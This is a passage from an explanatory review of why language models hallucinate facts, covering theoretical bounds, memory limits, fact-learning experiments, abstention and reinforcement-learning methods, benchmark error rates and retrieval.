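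The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each answer is random and independent of the others. One person's birthday therefore gives no information about anyone else's, so the bound predicts errors but not borrowing. DeepSeek-V3's answers about Adam Kalai's birthday look like guesses rather than borrowed facts. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

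The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and output "I don't know" for all others would never make an error. Fine-tuning can therefore avoid the bound by teaching a model to decline to answer.

Scholarly references fit this explanation less well. Most publications appear several times on the web, in journals, CVs and announcements, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models often get references wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. Interference between similar papers could be one cause, and the Kaplan error could be an example.

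### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the false answers that remain after fine-tuning to the way researchers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. In a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but it got over three quarters of the questions wrong, far more than GPT-5-mini did.

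Their remedy is to subtract *L* points for each wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above

*t = L ÷ (1 + L)*

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

This explains why a model answers at all, but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. Better grading should help most with weak defaults, such as the 55% probability the model gave to football as the obscure fencer's sport. A confidence threshold of 75% would stop that answer. It would not stop the borrowed answer in the associative-memory example, which had a probability of 95%, as long as the model's confidence matched that probability.

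### Limited memory

Guo and Li (2026) consider a more favorable case in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. The training data contains every fact, so the model can treat any other claim as false. It only has to memorize which of a vast number of plausible claims are true and give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1.

They prove that a model with limited memory does best, under the usual penalty for confident errors, if it gives every fact the same high confidence. Most false claims get a confidence of zero, but a fraction *q* of them get exactly the same confidence as the facts. The size of that fraction depends only on the memory available:

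*bits per fact = log₂(1 ÷ q)*

If a model stores 10 bits per fact, it can't tell one false claim in 1,024 from a fact. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so about 30% of people would have at least one wrong date that the model couldn't tell from the right one. With 20 bits, fewer than one person in 2,000 would.

Raising the confidence cutoff doesn't help with these claims, because any cutoff that removes them also removes the facts. A model can instead be designed to forget some facts so that it makes fewer errors, and Guo and Li's formula gives the tradeoff. With 4 bits of memory per fact, a model could accept every fact, but it would also accept 1 in 16 false claims. To accept only about 1 in 1,000 false claims with the same memory, it would have to reject half of the facts.

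In Guo and Li's experiments, small transformers learned 15,145 random strings, and a Qwen model with 2 billion weights learned 10,000 identifiers, which in some runs were real book numbers. Some false strings got the same high scores as true ones, as the theory predicts. The models needed 12% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. When training put more weight on recalling facts, the models also accepted more false claims, so Guo and Li recommend more emphasis on rejecting them.

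For simplicity, the proof treats all false claims alike, so the resemblance between two composers has no effect on the result. The theorem predicts how many false claims a model will accept, but not whether those claims will be true of a similar composer.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, add facts that follow from rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that knows the rule can work out the third fact but must still store the first two. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model keeps from training as follows:

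*total = rules + individual facts + a record of which examples it saw*

If the model recalls all *n* individual facts, the share of false claims that it also accepts is at least

*e^(−(total − rules − record) ÷ n)*

With 10 nats (about 14.4 bits) per fact and none used for rules, the minimum is about 1 false claim in 22,000. If rules take up 4 of the 10 nats, it rises to about 1 in 400. In the experiments, small transformers learned an artificial network of relations like the family example. Increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made a model of a given size accept more false claims, and larger models did better. These results are only qualitative because Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much information went to rules and how much to facts.

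They describe hallucination as an "unwanted generalization" of confidence from facts to non-facts. Despite the resemblance, this differs from the neighbor route because the facts in their proof are again random, so no false claim is more similar to a fact than any other.

These proofs all leave out the structure that real facts have. A model that is short of memory can save space by guessing a person's nationality from the form of their name, as in the case of Kye Ji-Su. It would be natural for the unavoidable errors to be borrowed facts, but nobody has proved that they are. It is also unclear how close the largest models are to these limits. The strongest models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a shortage of memory probably matters more for things without a Wikipedia page.

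### Teaching the facts better

A model can memorize a sentence without learning the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Much of the research on this uses invented biographies, a method that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023. *How do language models learn facts?* recounts their finding that a model needs to see a fact in sufficiently varied wording to learn it in a usable form. They also found that adding "celebrities", invented people with many biographies each, helped the model learn about the rest, who had only one each.

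*How do language models learn facts?* offers a partial explanation. The researchers trained a transformer with 44 million weights on people who each had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They worded each biography differently and tested the model on wordings it hadn't seen for that person. Learning went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, so it could give good default answers.
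2. Its performance then stayed flat for a time nearly proportional to the number of people.
3. Finally, it learned facts about individuals.

During the flat stage, the model was learning to attend to the person's name. To test whether this was the bottleneck, the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed this stage, and the flat stage disappeared. A model passes it sooner when some people appear often in the training data, and the attention patterns it learns then apply to everyone.

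Each extra biography of a celebrity takes the place of one about somebody else. The researchers varied this balance by making a person's frequency proportional to 1 ÷ rank^*α*, where *α* = 0 gives everyone the same frequency. The flat stage was shortest with *α* between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10,000 people and *α* = 0.7, the most common person appears about 630 times as often as the rarest. Once the model has learned where to look, equal frequencies are best, because the rarest people take the longest to learn. The most successful schedule trained on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

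Famous entities may therefore both help and harm recall of facts about obscure ones. Training on them teaches the model how to look up a fact, but according to the overshadowing account it also supplies answers that compete with the right one. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it measured how well the model predicted the right attributes, not whose attributes it gave when it was wrong.

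Better training on known people didn't teach the model to recognize unknown ones either. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people it had never seen, although it was less confident about them than about the people it knew. Varied wording and better schedules can prevent default answers about people in the training text, but preventing them for anyone else requires another method.

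A 2024 method targets the wrong-relation route more directly. Older models sometimes named Toronto as Canada's capital because the two names often appear together. Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied overshadowing) tried to teach facts using text in which such co-occurrence didn't help. Their ordinary text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. Their alternative text gave several cities a color, then identified the capital only by its color. For example, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. All three cities appear with France equally often, so a model has to connect the statements to find the capital.

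The researchers fine-tuned models on invented countries, cities and animals. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Direct statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on direct statements gave the capital nearly the same probability whether the sentence read "the capital city is" or "the capital city is not". They had learned that the words go together, but not how they are related. Training on indirect statements largely removed this problem.

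Part of the benefit carried over to real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions that combine several facts rose from 61.3% with direct statements to 74.6% with indirect ones. For a model with 70 billion weights, it rose from 77.9% to 85.7%. Accuracy on simple questions was slightly lower with indirect statements.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that works with ordinary text. They fine-tuned a model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their earlier weights, and trained it again. The reset removed much of what the model had learned from co-occurrence and forced the lower layers to learn more. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on the invented multiple-choice questions, but only from 30.9% to 33.0% on real questions.

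These results are encouraging for the wrong-relation route, though the researchers didn't count wrong-relation errors. The invented dataset had only 20 pairs of facts. Rewriting a large share of the web in this indirect form would be hard. The method also requires someone to know the right fact, so it can't help with an obscure person whose birthplace nobody has written down.

### Teaching a model to decline

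If a model can't learn every fact, training can still give it a better fallback than guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues argued in 2024 that the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning data control how a model hallucinates. If developers pair questions the model can't answer with confident answers, they may teach it to answer unfamiliar questions confidently in general. Pairing those questions with "I don't know" should give it a safer fallback. This approach suits the default route best, because it requires the model to detect that the target is unfamiliar.

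More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains, a common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*λ* for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth

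*p − λ(1 − p)*

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when *p* is above *λ* ÷ (1 + *λ*), the same threshold as for a graded test. TruthRL sets *λ* to 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of *λ*. The 2026 paper's method lets users adjust the confidence target of a single model, and it largely preserves the model's general abilities.

A higher confidence threshold makes a model withhold more right answers. Suppose a model gets 100 questions and its confidence is accurate. Its confidence is 90% for 40 answers, 60% for 30 and 20% for the other 30.

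| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 4 | 60 |

The first step loses 6 right answers but avoids 24 errors, which is a good trade for most purposes. The second loses 18 more right answers and avoids only 12 more errors. The four remaining errors are those the model was most confident about, and they would include confident borrowed facts.

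*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, adjusts the reward for declining to answer based on the question. It estimates the probability that the model's true accuracy on the question is below a threshold, based on how often the model's other attempts at it were right, and uses that probability to set the reward. For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and every level of accuracy is equally likely beforehand. If one of four attempts was right, the probability is 81%, so declining earns a high reward. If three were right, the probability is 19%, so the reward is lower.

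This reward would favor declining over giving a borrowed fact. A model that gives the neighbor's birthplace every time is always wrong, so declining should earn close to the maximum. But training can't reinforce declining if the model never declines in any of its attempts. The model also has to learn to decline on new questions, for which no one has checked the answers. Cheang and colleagues' refusal tuning mostly failed to carry over in this way for errors that depended strongly on the name, and reinforcement learning may have the same problem.

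Abstention training can thus prevent errors from the default route fairly well, and errors from the neighbor route when the resemblance is weak enough that the model has low confidence. Errors from the wrong-relation route are probably the hardest to prevent this way, because the model has learned about the target and has retrieved something that is in fact associated with it.

### When training reinforces false facts

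Reinforcement learning can also strengthen errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied this in reasoning models, which developers usually reward only for the final answer. If a model states in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain, training makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement.

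They tested six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with up to 30 billion weights. For each of two question sets, the models trained on 3,609 questions. One set, TriviaQA, covers general knowledge. The other, QuALITY, is about particular articles and stories, which the models first studied in additional training. The experiment went as follows:

1. For each training question that the model got right in some attempts but not others, they picked one correct attempt at random.
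2. GPT-4.1-mini found a false statement in its reasoning, checking against the source story or web pages.
3. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question with the false fact and three other wrong answers as options.
4. They gave this question to copies of the model saved at different points in training.

The memorization score is

*average rate of choosing the false fact after the model was rewarded for it − rate just before*

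Some of the increase could come from a general change in the model, such as growing confidence. To control for this, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from questions the model never trained on.

| Average of six models | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| False facts from rewarded attempts | +5.7 points | +4.0 points |
| False facts from questions without training | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The rewarded facts gained in every model and on both question sets. Their probability as free text also jumped right after the relevant training step, while the control facts did not rise comparably. This is good evidence that the reward caused the change. The gain was modest, at four to six points per false fact, but such facts were common. GPT-4.1-mini found one in 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning, depending on the model and question set.

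Whether the model retracted the false fact made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted facts differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. Retracting a false step is useful in mathematics because the model can still reach the right result, but in a question about facts, the false statement remains in the text that training reinforces.

**Hard questions.** False facts from questions that the model rarely got right had higher scores. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from the training method, GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

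*strength of the update = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and only right answers earn a point. The update for a right attempt has a strength of 2.6 if it is the only one, but 0.4 if seven are right. A false fact in the only right attempt is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly as one in an attempt where seven are right. Questions about obscure entities are typically hard, so they may be especially prone to this effect, although the study didn't sort questions by popularity.

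The researchers replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. Models picked "None of the above" 7.2 percentage points less often after training had rewarded the false fact. In the largest Qwen model on QuALITY, the rate fell from 42% to 24%. The control facts showed no consistent change. Ordinary training for accuracy can therefore undo some of what abstention training is supposed to teach.

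The models also chose the earlier false facts about as often as before when Atmakuru and Goyal trained them on the same questions for a second round. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.7 to 5.1 points. Self-distillation uses a similar penalty and protected old facts well, so a stronger penalty might work better here too, though the models might then learn less.

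A multiple-choice test can show that a model has become more likely to choose a false fact, but not how often it would produce that fact unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal also didn't check where the false statements came from, so some may be borrowed and others invented. If a model reasoning about an obscure composer borrows the name of a famous composer's teacher, then gets the obscure composer's birthplace right, this process could make a passing mistake persist. This could happen by any of the three routes, since the reward doesn't depend on why the statement was wrong.

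Training could reward accurate reasoning as well as right answers, but that requires checking every sentence, which takes a lot of work when the reasoning is long. Penalizing every false statement could also discourage the model from considering possibilities and rejecting them, which is part of why reasoning is useful.

### How often leading models are wrong

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Many are hard, such as one that asks in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. They reported scores with and without a penalty of one point per error, and the difference between the two gives the error rate:

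| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| with agreement check | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| with agreement check | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| with agreement check | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| with agreement check | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check measures how many right answers a model loses by declining more often, though it isn't a form of training. Gemini lost 10 points of right answers and avoided 19 points of errors, while GPT-5 lost 7 and avoided 30. Of the answers that passed the check, between 13% (Gemini) and 37% (Claude) were still wrong. As with other consistency checks, the remaining errors are those the model tends to repeat.

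With a penalty of 1, stating the rule in the question raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check. They would have done better by declining every question, so they were still badly overconfident when errors were heavily penalized.

Newer models may do better on this test, but they still make factual errors. GPT-5.4 got more than a fifth of its statements wrong in *Beyond Questions*. None of these figures separates borrowed facts from other errors. A model could halve its error rate by declining to answer when it has no idea, and still give as many borrowed facts as before. To measure progress on borrowed facts, a benchmark would need to record whether each wrong answer is true of a neighbor, or of the target in a different relation.

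### Looking facts up

Retrieval avoids much of the limit on memory because documents can hold the facts instead of the weights (Guo and Li; Xu and colleagues). It should help most with the default route by supplying the missing fact, and it can correct a wrong relation if the page clearly states the right one. The neighbor route is harder to prevent because the system first has to find the right entity. A search for an obscure composer may return only a page about a better-known namesake, and the model may then give the namesake's birthplace and cite that page. If the results cover both people, the model can still merge them, as Bing did with Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle. Checking the page against other details in the question, such as a profession or a date, would catch many of these mistakes, but this isn't possible when the question contains only a name.
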